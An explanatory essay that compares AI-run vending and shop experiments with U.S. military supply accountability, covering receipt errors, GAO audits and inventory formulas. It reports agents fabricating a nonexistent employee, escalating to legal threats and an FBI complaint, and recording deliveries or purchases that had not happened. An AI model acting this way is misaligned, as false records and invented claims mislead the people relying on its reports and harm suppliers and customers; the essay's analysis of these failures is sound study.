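# What AI-Run Shop Experiments Suggest About AI Agents in Military Logistics

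## The shop experiments and the military jobs they resemble

In March 2025, a Claude language model nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the firm that stocked the shop. Andon Labs had no such employee, and when someone who did work there pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Anthropic reported the exchange that June.

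The shop was the first stage of Project Vend, one of several experiments since 2025 in which researchers have let language models manage small real or simulated retail businesses for weeks or simulated months. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that handles short tasks well can keep doing a simple job over a long period without a person stepping in. A shop is a good test because stock, money and promises to customers carry over from one day to the next, so the effects of a mistake can last for days.

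A military supply unit does much the same work. It orders, receives, stores and issues goods and records what it has done, and it does so for years as staff come and go. Few of these steps are hard on their own. The difficulty lies in keeping track of goods, such as knowing three weeks after ordering oil filters that they are still on a lorry, and in leaving a record that the next clerk can trust. The shop experiments offer evidence about that kind of continuity in a setting where a failure usually costs a few dollars. But their designers had businesses in mind. Unlike a shop, which sells to whoever pays, a supply unit issues goods to whoever has the authority and the need, so the comparison has to be made job by job, and for some jobs it is weak.

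### Agents, context windows and scaffolding

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) defines an agent as a program that lets such a model take actions by itself to complete a task. The simplest such program is a loop. It gives the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to send an e-mail or read the cash balance. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history, and starts again. The tools set the limits of what the agent can do. It can change prices only if it has a tool for doing so, and it cannot pay anyone without access to a payment system.

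The history soon becomes a problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit is called its context window, and developers measure it in tokens (short words or pieces of words). In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the program normally passes on the last 30,000 tokens, roughly 20,000 words of English, and drops everything earlier. The text the model uses to choose its next step may therefore no longer include an order from three weeks ago. The model does not store the shop's history anywhere else, so the agent has to write down what it will need and look it up later. Backlund and Petersson gave their agent three places for this: a scratchpad for free text, a store that returns an entry under its exact label, and a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. Claudius had note-taking tools for the same reason, and Anthropic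 gives current balances and projected cash flow as examples of what to record in them.

The agent writes its own notes, though, and they can be wrong from the start. Suppose it writes "delivery arrived" on the day the supplier promised the goods, without checking that they came. Weeks later, when the original e-mails are out of view, it has only that note to rely on unless it also checks the inventory tool, which returns what the storeroom actually holds. Storeroom records can differ from the stock on the shelf, and an agent with a short context window relies mostly on the records.

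Developers use "scaffolding" to mean everything they build around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and any procedures the agent must follow. Two agents with the same model and different scaffolding can behave quite differently. Backlund and Petersson deliberately kept the scaffolding in Vending-Bench close to a bare loop, partly because elaborate scaffolding may favour some models over others. Anthropic kept adding scaffolding in Project Vend because it thought many early mistakes came from loose prompts and missing business tools. Vending-Bench scores are therefore mainly evidence about models, while Project Vend is evidence about a model and its scaffolding together. An army that put an agent into a supply unit would also be using a model and its scaffolding together.

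### The simulated shops

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench in February 2025. In it, an AI agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. To stock the machine, the agent searches the web for products that sell well, looks for nearby wholesalers and e-mails them. The wholesalers' names and addresses are real, but another language model writes their replies using public information about each company. An order must include the items, the quantities, the delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent gets a separate e-mail when they arrive.

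Moving goods from storage into the machine is physical work, so Backlund and Petersson added a sub-agent to stand in for a human or a robot. The sub-agent can stock the machine, collect the cash, set prices and check what the machine contains. The main agent gives it instructions in ordinary language and can ask it afterwards what it did. The business keeps stock both in storage and in the machine, and the main agent depends on the sub-agent for the stock in the machine, much as a supply sergeant depends on a soldier sent to the storeroom.

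In this version, a formula determines how much customers buy, and no customers write in to complain or ask for favours. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a usual sales volume and a price elasticity (how strongly sales fall as the price rises). The simulation then adjusts the volume for the price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, adds random noise, and caps the result at the stock in the machine.

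Each tool use moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also wait for the next day. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Because the limit is on messages, a busy agent gets through fewer days than an idle one. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, which is enough to give some idea of how much its performance varies but is a small sample for judging rare disasters. For comparison, they had one person do the task for five hours through a chat interface, but one person's result is weak evidence of how people in general would do. They also repeated the test on one smaller model with different starting balances, daily fees and memory sizes.

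The score is net worth at the end of the run:

net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold goods at their wholesale price

Under this rule, a dollar spent on stock still counts as a dollar in the score, even if the stock sits in storage until the last day. A supply officer could not value stock this way, because surplus takes up space and transport. The score also does not depend on who received the goods, which is often what matters most in military supply.

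Later in 2025 Andon Labs released a harder successor, Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent now runs its business for a full simulated year, and the published score averages five runs per model. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries come late or fail to come, and customers demand refunds. These changes bring the test closer to real supply, where goods may not arrive on the promised date. The score is also simpler, as it is just the agent's money balance at the end of the year. Stock left over on the final day adds nothing, so an agent has a reason to run down its stock as the year closes. A supply unit that did the same to improve its annual figures would start the next year without the stock it needs to do its job.

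Andon Labs has also built a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run one machine each. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside Andon Labs, has a single agent run 20 simulated machines for 180 days, with one warehouse supplying them all.

### Project Vend and the real shops

Claudius's shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers, and Anthropic told it that it could sell more than the usual office snacks. It had a real web search tool, note-taking tools, control of prices at the checkout, and an e-mail tool that could not send mail to the outside world.

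Andon Labs answered Claudius's e-mails in two roles. When Claudius asked for physical help, the firm's employees would come to the office and restock the shop. When Claudius wrote to wholesalers, Andon Labs replied in their place, although nobody had made this apparent to Claudius. This arrangement kept the experiment safe and cheap, but it limits what the experiment can show about supply. Because the same firm sold the goods and stocked the shelves, the experiment never included a disputed delivery between an independent shipper and receiver.

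The customers were Anthropic employees, who used Slack, a workplace messaging service, to ask Claudius for products, report delays and bargain. By Anthropic's own account, they began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The shop is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would cause trouble, but a better guide to what happens when people with spare time look for a weakness. Soldiers who want a part sooner than the rules allow are at least as inventive as those employees.

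Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes how the setup grew. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced the first model. Claudius received a database of customers, suppliers and orders; an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost; a web browser; a tool for setting itself reminders; and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic still withheld access to a payment interface, so that a human had to be involved in every purchase. It also added two agents. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting targets and receiving reports from Claudius, and Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic gave a version to *Wall Street Journal* reporters to see what people outside the company could do to it.

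Project Vend provides a different kind of evidence from the simulations. Andon Labs can run Vending-Bench five times with the same model, starting from the same position each time. Project Vend happened once, with real people whose behaviour changed as the novelty wore off, and Anthropic acknowledges that it kept altering the setup, without a clean break between the phases. When the shop did better after several changes at once, no one could say with confidence how much each had contributed. But the real shop also received the sort of request that a designer of simulations would never have thought to include.

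By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven physical machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). At every site, agents made the business decisions, and people from Andon Labs could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. The firm has since opened a full store in San Francisco, Andon Market. An agent named Luna handles hiring, inventory, prices and vendors there, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Two full-time employees of Andon Labs run the shop floor, according to Fortune (2026).

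### The path of an item through Army supply

Goods move through a military unit in much the same order as through a shop, but at most steps a named person has to sign. The U.S. Army's *Property Accountability* (AR 710-4, 2023) sets the Army's rules for requesting, receiving, accounting for, issuing and turning in a unit's property. It is subordinate to rules that cover all the services, including the Department of Defense's *Accountability and Management of DoD Equipment and Other Accountable Property* (2017, cited here in its June 2019 version).

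The Department requires a formal property record for any item of equipment that costs $5,000 or more, and for controlled, classified or sensitive items at any price. A radio that costs more than $5,000 and that a crew will mount in its truck therefore needs one.

The radio's path begins with a requisition, a formal request to the supply system that only certain people may make. The officer who answers for the unit's property uses DA Form 1687 to authorise people to request or collect supplies on that officer's behalf. *Temporary Hand Receipt Procedures*, an older U.S. Army course text, allows only the responsible or accountable officer and the people so authorised, who must carry valid identification, to sign for property. Warehouse staff also need to know who is authorised, so at one Army warehouse for training aids, unit commanders must submit the form with a copy of the orders that put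 them in charge.

Until the radio arrives it is due-in, which means that the unit has ordered it but has not yet received and recorded it. A promised delivery date does not change the records. The distinction between due-in and received items is old. The U.S. Army added a due-in status file to units' repair-parts records in a pamphlet whose unit-supply procedures AR 710-4 has since replaced. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the sending organisation remains accountable for the radio until the receiver formally acknowledges receipt, and must resolve any discrepancy in the shipment.

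When the radio arrives, an authorised representative of the unit checks it against its papers and signs for it. If the serial number is wrong or a component is missing, the unit should report it then. The Army Study Guide, an unofficial reference site for soldiers, lists reporting all discrepancies at receipt among the duties of unit supply. The radio is on hand once it is physically there and the record has been updated.

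An accountable property officer, whom each part of the Department must appoint in writing, keeps that record. Army units usually call this person the property book officer, after the property book, the unit's master list of equipment. The officer must ensure that a completed transaction reaches the system within seven working days, though each service defines when a transaction is complete. The entry includes the serial number, quantity, location, condition, date, and a reference to the supporting document, such as a receiving report. An auditor should be able to trace the radio back through every change.

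Next the radio goes to the people who will use it. The accountable officer has already signed for the whole property book after an inventory. According to U.S. Army course material, a named user then signs a hand receipt, DA Form 2062, accepting responsibility for the listed items, and may pass some of them further down on a subhand receipt. Under the Army Field Support Battalion-Riley's *AFSBn-Riley ICPBO SOP* (2021), the local procedures of one property book office, continued support depends on a signed hand receipt, and the office returns documents with errors to the unit's primary hand receipt holder for correction.

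Somebody then mounts the radio in the truck. AR 710-4 does not list installation among the stages in its statement of purpose, and who inspects the work and who declares the truck fit for use are maintenance questions. In the property record, the radio has a new location and perhaps a new condition, but the person who signed for it is still responsible for it. To check the record against the actual property, the Department of Defense requires a physical inventory at least every three years, and at least every year for classified or sensitive items.

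A cheaper part, such as an alternator for the same truck, follows a similar route with fewer signatures. The Department's equipment instruction excludes operating materials and supplies, a category that can include spare parts, so the radio's rules do not automatically apply. A separate Department of Defense policy still requires the Department to account for all its unconsumed assets through physical inventories and to reconcile warehouse records. At unit level, Army course material exempts expendable items from hand receipts, except for sensitive items and tools from the tool room. Once a mechanic has bolted the alternator into the truck, an inventory team can no longer count it as a separate item on a shelf. Whether the unit can later tell if the part went into that truck or if someone took it home depends largely on what people wrote down at the time of the repair.

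None of this requires a human to do the data entry. The Department of Defense wants electronic transactions wherever practicable, and it requires barcode scanners or similar devices unless a commander documents the reason for an exception and reaffirms it every two years. A scan at the loading dock gives a software agent a better record than its own notes. The signatures, however, must come from people, because each one ties a particular person to a particular item.

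### Matching the experiments to the jobs

None of the shops reproduces the whole path, and they differ in which stretch of it they cover.

| Experiment | Military jobs it resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Receiving ordered stock; deciding how much to reorder; directing someone else's physical work | Requests from people; priority between users; maintenance; signed custody |
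| Vending-Bench 2 | The same, with unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and disputed claims | Priority by need; maintenance; signed custody |
| Project Vend | Answering requests from people who bargain; reporting to a superior (second phase) | An independent supplier; priority by need; maintenance; signed custody |
| AutoVend | Distributing stock from one warehouse to many sites | Requests from people; maintenance; signed custody |

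The shop experiments most closely resemble military logistics in receiving goods. The agent in Vending-Bench gets an order confirmation with an expected date and a later message that the goods have arrived, and it can check the storeroom inventory. A military supply clerk works from much the same information. Maintenance is the least similar. Claudius could run out of drinks, but its job did not include working out why a refrigerator had stopped cooling, choosing the right spare part or deciding whether the repair was reliable.

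## Receiving stock: telling what is on order from what is on hand

Most of the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation had come. The agent's day started in the morning, but the goods could arrive later, so when the agent told its sub-agent to fill the machine, the sub-agent found nothing in storage and reported an error. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could easily have recovered by waiting for the delivery e-mail or checking the inventory again later. The agents usually looked for some other explanation, and few of them resumed selling.

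Being wrong about a delivery for a few hours is a small mistake, and supply clerks make it too. The runs are worth following in detail because of what the agents went on to do based on that mistake.

### From a failed restocking to the FBI

The best-known case is the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which lasted about 18 simulated days. Sonnet ordered goods, wrongly treated them as delivered, and told the sub-agent to stock them, which it could not do. Sonnet also misread the rules, taking the limit for business failure to be ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It later counted $476 remaining, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

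Acting as if it had little time left, Sonnet searched the web for emergency contacts. It tried to reach a support team and wrote to an executive team about a "critical system failure", but neither team existed. Then it announced that the business was closing. The simulation has no procedure for closing a business, so the usual $2 fee was charged the next day. Sonnet reported the fee as an unauthorised charge. Some messages later, it reported the fee as a financial cybercrime in an e-mail addressed to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

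Whenever a model stops using its tools, the program sends it a standard reminder to continue. Sonnet replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It answered later reminders with imitation entries from a crime database and once by declaring that the business was physically impossible. The closing notice was message 245 of the run, and the last message, which was empty, was number 1,076.

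Some of this reasoning would have been sound if its premise had been true, since a firm that had closed would be right to object to a daily charge. Sonnet's first mistake was about whether the goods were in the storeroom, and it never went back to check, although it had a tool for doing so.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, did check the storeroom, but only once, before the goods arrived. It concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and it wrote to him every day. It first gave him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually gave him one second. It demanded a refund of $272.50 and, with damages added, a total of $30,926.50. Later it told the sub-agent to prepare a court filing and a press release. The supplier was simulated too, so nobody was harmed, but a real wholesaler with a signed delivery note would probably have stopped dealing with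 the customer long before that.

The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same mistake about goods in transit. The agent tried for a while to find someone who could fix the problem. Later it started typing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them in the format the program could carry out. It would announce that it was moving to the next day, but the day would not change. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also did not recognise that its orders were still on the way, and wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money. In another Sonnet run, the agent attributed poor sales to the machine's location.

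One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring its business a failure and spending hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. It then reread an e-mail about the delivery and noticed from the date that the e-mail had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It told the sub-agent to try again, and sales resumed, although nobody had given it new information.

### The average and the worst run

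Sonnet nevertheless had the highest mean net worth of any model, $2,217.93 over five runs that each started with $500. The one person who did the task finished with $844.05, and o3-mini averaged $906.86. But only three of Sonnet's five runs ended above $500. Its worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and o3-mini's worst ended at $369.05.

The worst run matters more to a supply unit than to an investor. An investor with fifty vending machines can accept a few failures if the rest do well, but a battalion has only one storeroom, and a good result in another battalion does not repair its trucks. The human did best on that measure, but had only one run, while each model had five. The participant told Backlund and Petersson that bankruptcy would have been very unlikely even over many runs, which is plausible but untested.

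Sonnet's best run shows that the model could do the job. It tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold, and it worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human did not. After telling the sub-agent to restock, Sonnet also tended to ask what it had done, while the other models generally did not. Asking is a form of receipt check, but it comes a step late, because the agent has already decided that the goods are in the building before it confirms that they went into the machine.

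### Whether the agents simply forgot

Backlund and Petersson doubt that forgetting caused the breakdowns, even though the models saw only the latest part of their history. If a full memory were the cause, models whose memory filled early should also have stopped selling early. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the dates rise together in a straight line. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before. They also ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones.

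Nine averages are weak evidence, because each one mixes runs that failed in the first week with runs that went on for months, and the test of memory size used a single model. Backlund himself later gave a different emphasis. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he said that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of", and recalled this as almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench. One of the hosts suggested that repetition made things worse, because an agent that has tried to quit keeps seeing the same $2 charge, and each new charge adds to the confusion.

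These accounts fit together if a breakdown starts for one reason and continues for another. Sonnet's memory took 51 days to fill on average, and its shortest run went wrong within 18, so it probably still had the order and the promised date in memory when it drew the wrong conclusion from the date. After that, its own alarmed messages made up more and more of the text from which it chose its next step, and a longer memory would have retained more of them. An army would therefore not fix the delivery-date error by buying a model with a bigger context window.

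### What later agents do

Newer models have long since replaced all of these. In the same interview Backlund said that models in Vending-Bench 2 now "survive the full year all the time", and he agreed that later models suffer less from this kind of breakdown. He was describing his own company's test, and he gave no rate for the delivery-date error. Survival is also a coarse measure, because an agent could record a dozen deliveries one day too early, lose a few sales each time, and still finish the year with a profit. His remark is therefore decent evidence that the long spirals have become rare, but much weaker evidence that agents now wait for goods to arrive before counting them.

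Reports from real shops suggest that the underlying habit of recording what should have happened as if it had happened outlasted the spirals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes vending agents that gave customers false information about the status of special orders. The firm judged most of these cases unintentional. Sometimes the correct information no longer fit in the context window, and sometimes the agent had not used a tool that would have checked its claim. Checking the order record would prevent both kinds of error, although memory does matter in the first.

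In a more recent case, described in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Vendo the job of buying supplies for a Fortune conference, and about 25 editors and reporters sent it requests. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as procured when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time. Vendo's mistake came one stage earlier than Sonnet's, because it recorded purchases it had not yet made, whereas Sonnet counted goods that were already on the way. The effect on the person waiting is the same, since in both cases the records list items that are not on the shelf.

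Lukas Petersson, the firm's other founder, attributed Vendo's trouble to volume. He said it does very well with a single task but becomes overwhelmed with a hundred requests in parallel. A supply office routinely has many requisitions open at once, and the goods arrive out of order, in partial shipments and from different sources. Vending-Bench was an easy test of this because it had only one machine and a handful of suppliers.

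### Receipts that come late or never

The agents confused two figures that military supply keeps apart: stock that is due-in, meaning on order, and stock on hand, which the unit can issue today. Goods move from due-in to on hand only through a receipt, which requires someone to have seen them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in 2000 that the Navy's item managers, who look after the stock of particular items across the service, rely on receipt notifications in their records to track what has arrived. If no notification comes, the manager's records still show the shipment as in transit, even if it has been lost or is already on the right shelf.

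For a time this happened on a very large scale. According to GAO's *Department of Defense In-Transit Inventory*, the Department started about 21 million shipments in fiscal year 1997. It had a notice of receipt for 8.3 million of them, and their average shipping time was 13 days. The other 12.4 million, which held about 1.4 billion items, had no specific notice and had been outstanding for 145 days on average. GAO cautioned that a missing notice does not mean the goods are missing. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1999) reported that the Navy was responsible for almost half of these unacknowledged shipments.

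The Navy had been unable to account for more than $3 billion worth of goods in transit, including classified and sensitive items. It later obtained receipts for 45 of the 79 shipments in question. In GAO's *Department of the Navy* (2000), investigators followed up 23 of the other 34 and found that 20 had reached their destination, although the Navy had written them off as lost. Faulty procedures and computer systems had kept the receipts from being reported.

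The same mistake occurred in the Haiku run, where the agent also made threats. Sonnet made the opposite mistake by recording a receipt too early, whereas the Navy's records showed receipts too late or never. In both cases the stock figures no longer match what is on the shelf, so people who plan by them may order what they already have or promise what they lack. When the goods are sensitive, late posting also makes a theft hard to tell from a clerical delay, because the shipment looks permanently in transit. GAO warned about fraud for this reason.

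The remedies were mostly about confirming that shipments had arrived. GAO recommended that the Navy comply with its existing procedures for acknowledging shipments and emphasize following up on unconfirmed ones. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented. By August 2000, according to GAO's *Defense Inventory* (2000), the Navy had designed the "Brute Force" initiative, which improved the matching of records by hand until programmers could change the automated systems. The problem recurred with the Navy's repair contractors. In 2004 GAO recommended that the Navy require them to acknowledge government material sent to them, and that it follow up on unconfirmed receipts within the 45 days that the rules then set.

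These figures are more than twenty years old, so they do not show how often the Navy loses track of shipments today. Recent audits are broader, but they do not suggest that the records have become reliable. The inspector general of the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, audits the Department's accounts every year. For fiscal 2025, DoW OIG (2026) again issued a disclaimer of opinion, which means that the Department could not supply enough reliable evidence for the auditors to judge its financial statements. The auditors also listed 26 material weaknesses, or serious gaps in financial controls. A GAO report that draws on fiscal 2024 figures found that the Air Force may not know about some equipment it has in stock and risks buying more unnecessarily. That finding concerns equipment records in general, and the cause was missing instructions and system updates, not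 late receipts.

Training is also a factor. The Department of Defense reported that its deputy inspector general for audit, Brett Mansfield, told a congressional hearing in April 2025 that warehouse workers may not understand how receiving and recording stock affects the accounts. An agent would not find the paperwork tedious, but it would rely on records that such workers made. If it had checked the Navy's system for those 20 shipments, it would have wrongly concluded that they had not arrived.

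### Forty filters, ordered twice

The damage from an early receipt is easiest to see in a ledger. Supply planners decide when to reorder by looking at a figure called the inventory position:

inventory position = on hand + on order − backorders

A backorder is a request that the unit has accepted but cannot yet fill. The formula includes goods on order so that the unit does not order them twice, and it subtracts backorders because that quantity is already promised. A planner who counted only the stock on hand would place a new order every day until the first delivery arrived.

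Suppose a unit has run out of fuel filters. Its rule is to order 40 whenever the inventory position falls to 10 or below. It orders on day 1, and the supplier promises delivery on day 8. The numbers are invented, but the first mistake comes from Vending-Bench. Each sum lists its terms in the same order as the formula.

| Event | Agent's ledger | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the agent orders 40 filters | 0 + 40 − 0 = 40 | 0 + 40 − 0 = 40 |
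| Day 8, early morning: the agent records them as received because the date has come | 40 + 0 − 0 = 40 | 0 + 40 − 0 = 40 |
| Day 8, mid-morning: a workshop asks for 12, and the storeroom has none | 40 + 0 − 12 = 28 | 0 + 40 − 12 = 28 |
| Day 8, noon: the agent writes off the 40 as lost | 0 + 0 − 12 = −12 | 0 + 40 − 12 = 28 |
| Day 8, just after noon: the agent orders another 40 | 0 + 40 − 12 = 28 | 0 + 80 − 12 = 68 |
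| Day 8, afternoon: the first 40 arrive, and 12 go to the workshop | 28 + 0 − 0 = 28 | 28 + 40 − 0 = 68 |
| Day 15: the second 40 arrive | No open order to match them | 68 + 0 − 0 = 68 |

The early receipt moves 40 filters from "on order" to "on hand" without changing the inventory position, so a supervisor who watched only that total would see nothing wrong. The error comes to light when someone asks for a filter. Even then, the total is correct, and the reorder rule, left alone, would order nothing.

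The harmful mistake happens at noon, when the agent sees an empty shelf but a ledger showing 40 filters, and decides that the filters have disappeared. It takes them out of the sum, the position drops to −12, and the rule, correctly applied to a false number, triggers an order. In the afternoon the agent matches the first delivery to the second order, because that is the only one still open. When the second delivery arrives a week later, the ledger has no order for it. The unit ends up with 68 filters when 28 would have been enough, and the paperwork doesn't account for the surplus.

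One check on the morning of day 8 prevents all of this. Before the agent moves anything from on order to on hand, it must have evidence other than a date that the goods arrived: an arrival notice, a scan at the dock or a count in the storeroom. With that check, the 40 filters stay on order, the workshop's request becomes a backorder, and the position is 0 + 40 − 12 = 28, so the agent buys nothing. By evening the unit has 28 filters and the workshop has its 12. Developers don't have to trust the model to remember the check, because the ledger program can reject any receipt entered without a reference to such evidence.

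The check would not prevent every unnecessary order. In Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent often bought new goods when the machine ran low, although it could have refilled the machine from its own storage. It was counting only part of its stock. The mistake did not show in the score, because unsold stock counted towards it. Two agents can also order the same thing if neither knows what the other is buying. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund described how Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and read the message only after paying. If Seymour had been a little quicker, the shop would probably have ended up with two. Agents can avoid this by recording each purchase in a shared ledger before they start to buy.

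A single check is not enough, as the Haiku run showed. The agent has to repeat the check until the goods arrive or a set deadline passes. If the deadline passes, the Navy's experience suggests that someone should look on the shelf before the agent writes to the supplier, and certainly before it orders another 40. Most of the Navy shipments that GAO followed up had been delivered without a reported receipt, so a system query alone would have given the wrong answer.

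## Deciding how much to stock and where

Even with accurate records, someone has to decide how much to order and where to keep it. Conventional inventory programs have made these decisions with fixed formulas for decades, so an agent that does worse is hard to justify. AutoVend compares the two directly by giving a conventional program the same business to run as the agent.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

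The agent in AutoVend supplies vending machines at six worksites, two campuses, four residential buildings, six commercial venues and two offices. It starts with 40,000 Chinese yuan (CNY), empty shelves and an empty warehouse, and chooses from 1,372 products. It pays for goods when it orders them, and they normally reach the warehouse three days later. Customers can buy only what is in a machine, which holds up to 200 units. The agent must send someone to fill the machines, which costs 35 CNY per machine per day regardless of how many units are loaded.

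Surplus stock costs money because the warehouse charges rent on every unit, products expire after 30 or 90 days, and each expired unit sold brings a fine of 1,000 CNY. When stock runs out, the agent loses sales and never learns how many customers it missed. An empty machine records no sales, which an agent could easily mistake for a lack of demand. A military storeroom has better information about unmet demand because it records backorders.

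Shi and colleagues based customer demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines, which together sold 220,128 units. They tested the model on eight weeks of sales not used to fit it, and the simulated total was within 0.7% of the real one. The simulation was much less accurate for individual machines. Its errors for each machine in each week added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's recent average. The researchers had to assume the profit margins, the shelf lives and how strongly customers react to prices.

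### The program the agents had to beat

The conventional program, or rule-based baseline, combines two textbook methods. One is the newsvendor ratio, named after a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy and cannot return the rest:

critical ratio = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + excess cost)

The shortage cost is the loss from being one unit short, and the excess cost is the loss from having one too many. Each unit added to the shelf saves the shortage cost if somebody needs it and adds the excess cost if nobody does. Another unit is worth adding as long as the chance that the existing stock will be enough is below the critical ratio. The planner should therefore hold the smallest quantity whose chance of covering demand is at least the critical ratio.

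Suppose a shop buys a snack for $1, sells it for $2 and throws it away if it hasn't sold by the next delivery. Being one short loses $1 of profit, and having one too many wastes $1, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50. Now suppose a truck needs a fuel pump to run, and will stand idle for ten days if the storeroom has none. If the commander values each day at $300, the shortage costs $3,000. A spare pump keeps its value but costs $30 to store until the next delivery, so the ratio is 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 30), or 0.99. If demand for each item averages four between deliveries and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the planner should stock four snacks but nine pumps.

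The $300 is a guess, since nobody can say exactly what a truck is worth on the day a unit needs it. But the number of pumps to stock does not depend on it very much. At $3,000 a day, the ratio rises to 0.999 and the planner holds 11 pumps instead of nine.

The other method is periodic order-up-to replenishment. At regular intervals, the program works out a target and orders the difference between the target and the inventory position. In the textbook version, the target has to last through the interval between reviews plus the delivery time:

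target = expected demand + z × standard deviation of demand

The factor z comes from the critical ratio and is about 1.64 for a ratio of 0.95. If a site expects to use 40 units over that period with a standard deviation of 10, its target is 57. With 20 units on the shelf and 15 on order, the program orders 22. AutoVend's baseline estimates demand and its variability from the past 30 days and refills the machines weekly. It also chooses products by their sales and adjusts prices through small trials. The agents could obtain all the information it has.

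### One agent above the baseline, four below

Each model ran the business three times. The table gives the averages.

| Operator | Final net assets (thousand CNY) | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 0.60% | 88.91% |
| Rule-based baseline | 210.97 | 0.17% | 64.65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 0.27% | 60.65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 1.85% | 82.40% |
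| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 0.16% | 32.48% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 0.60% | 42.29% |

All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, so none of these agents collapsed as the early Vending-Bench agents did. But only the three runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached the baseline, and all three beat it.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 47% win is too large to dismiss, but some of the advantage may not carry over to a supply unit. The model kept its machines fuller than any other operator, and in AutoVend a fuller machine attracts more customers. Shi and colleagues chose the strength of that effect. In a motor pool, a full parts store does not increase the need for alternators. The model was also worse than the baseline at deciding where its products should go. The researchers found that rearranging its assortments among the sites could have brought an improvement of about 7%, compared with less than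 3% for the baseline.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 would look good in many audits because it wasted the least stock and earned the most gross profit per yuan tied up in inventory. But it failed to keep its machines stocked. Machines were completely empty on 25.21% of site-days (one site-day is one machine on one day), or about five of the 20 machines on an average day. The missing products were often in the warehouse.

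An empty vending machine costs a shop one day's profit at one site, while the other 19 machines go on selling. In a unit that has to be ready to fight, a shortage usually does wider damage. A truck without a fuel pump can't run, even if the unit has plenty of tyres and filters, and if it was due to carry ammunition, other soldiers go without as well. Shortages also tend to come at the worst time, because heavy use breaks many vehicles at once and the enemy may cut the road to the warehouse. To be ready for that, a unit has to accept some waste, and an agent rewarded for avoiding waste would run down the stock during quiet months.

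These results come from one simulated world with the same random seed each time. The baseline did about as well with two other seeds, but the agents did not run with those seeds. Kimi K3's three results varied so much that their average is a poor guide to how a fourth run would go. The ranking is decent evidence that conventional software is still hard to beat at this job, but it gives little indication of how large the gap between that software and the agents would be elsewhere.

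### Four plans that went wrong

Shi and colleagues also describe four mistakes in detail, as illustrations rather than as a measure of how common they are. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 checked the warehouse's total stock of 4,701 units, but not the stock of each product, and planned 49 transfers to seven sites. The simulation rejected all 49 because the warehouse did not have enough of the products to be transferred. The agent then ended the day and waited for a delivery.

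In another run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of the products had no sales in that time. It already had 2,158 unexpired units of one such product in the warehouse when it ordered another 80.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to a campus machine on two consecutive days. The machine earned 5.14 CNY in gross profit between the visits. The second visit cost 35 CNY and added only four units of stock. The equivalent for a military supply unit would be sending a truck and its crew down a dangerous road to deliver four air filters.

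In the fourth case, GLM-5.3-Flash tried on day 163 to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. After the simulation rejected the plan, the model sensibly sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it submitted the same four impossible transfers and corrected them in the same way, so it could respond to an error message but had not changed the plan that caused the error.

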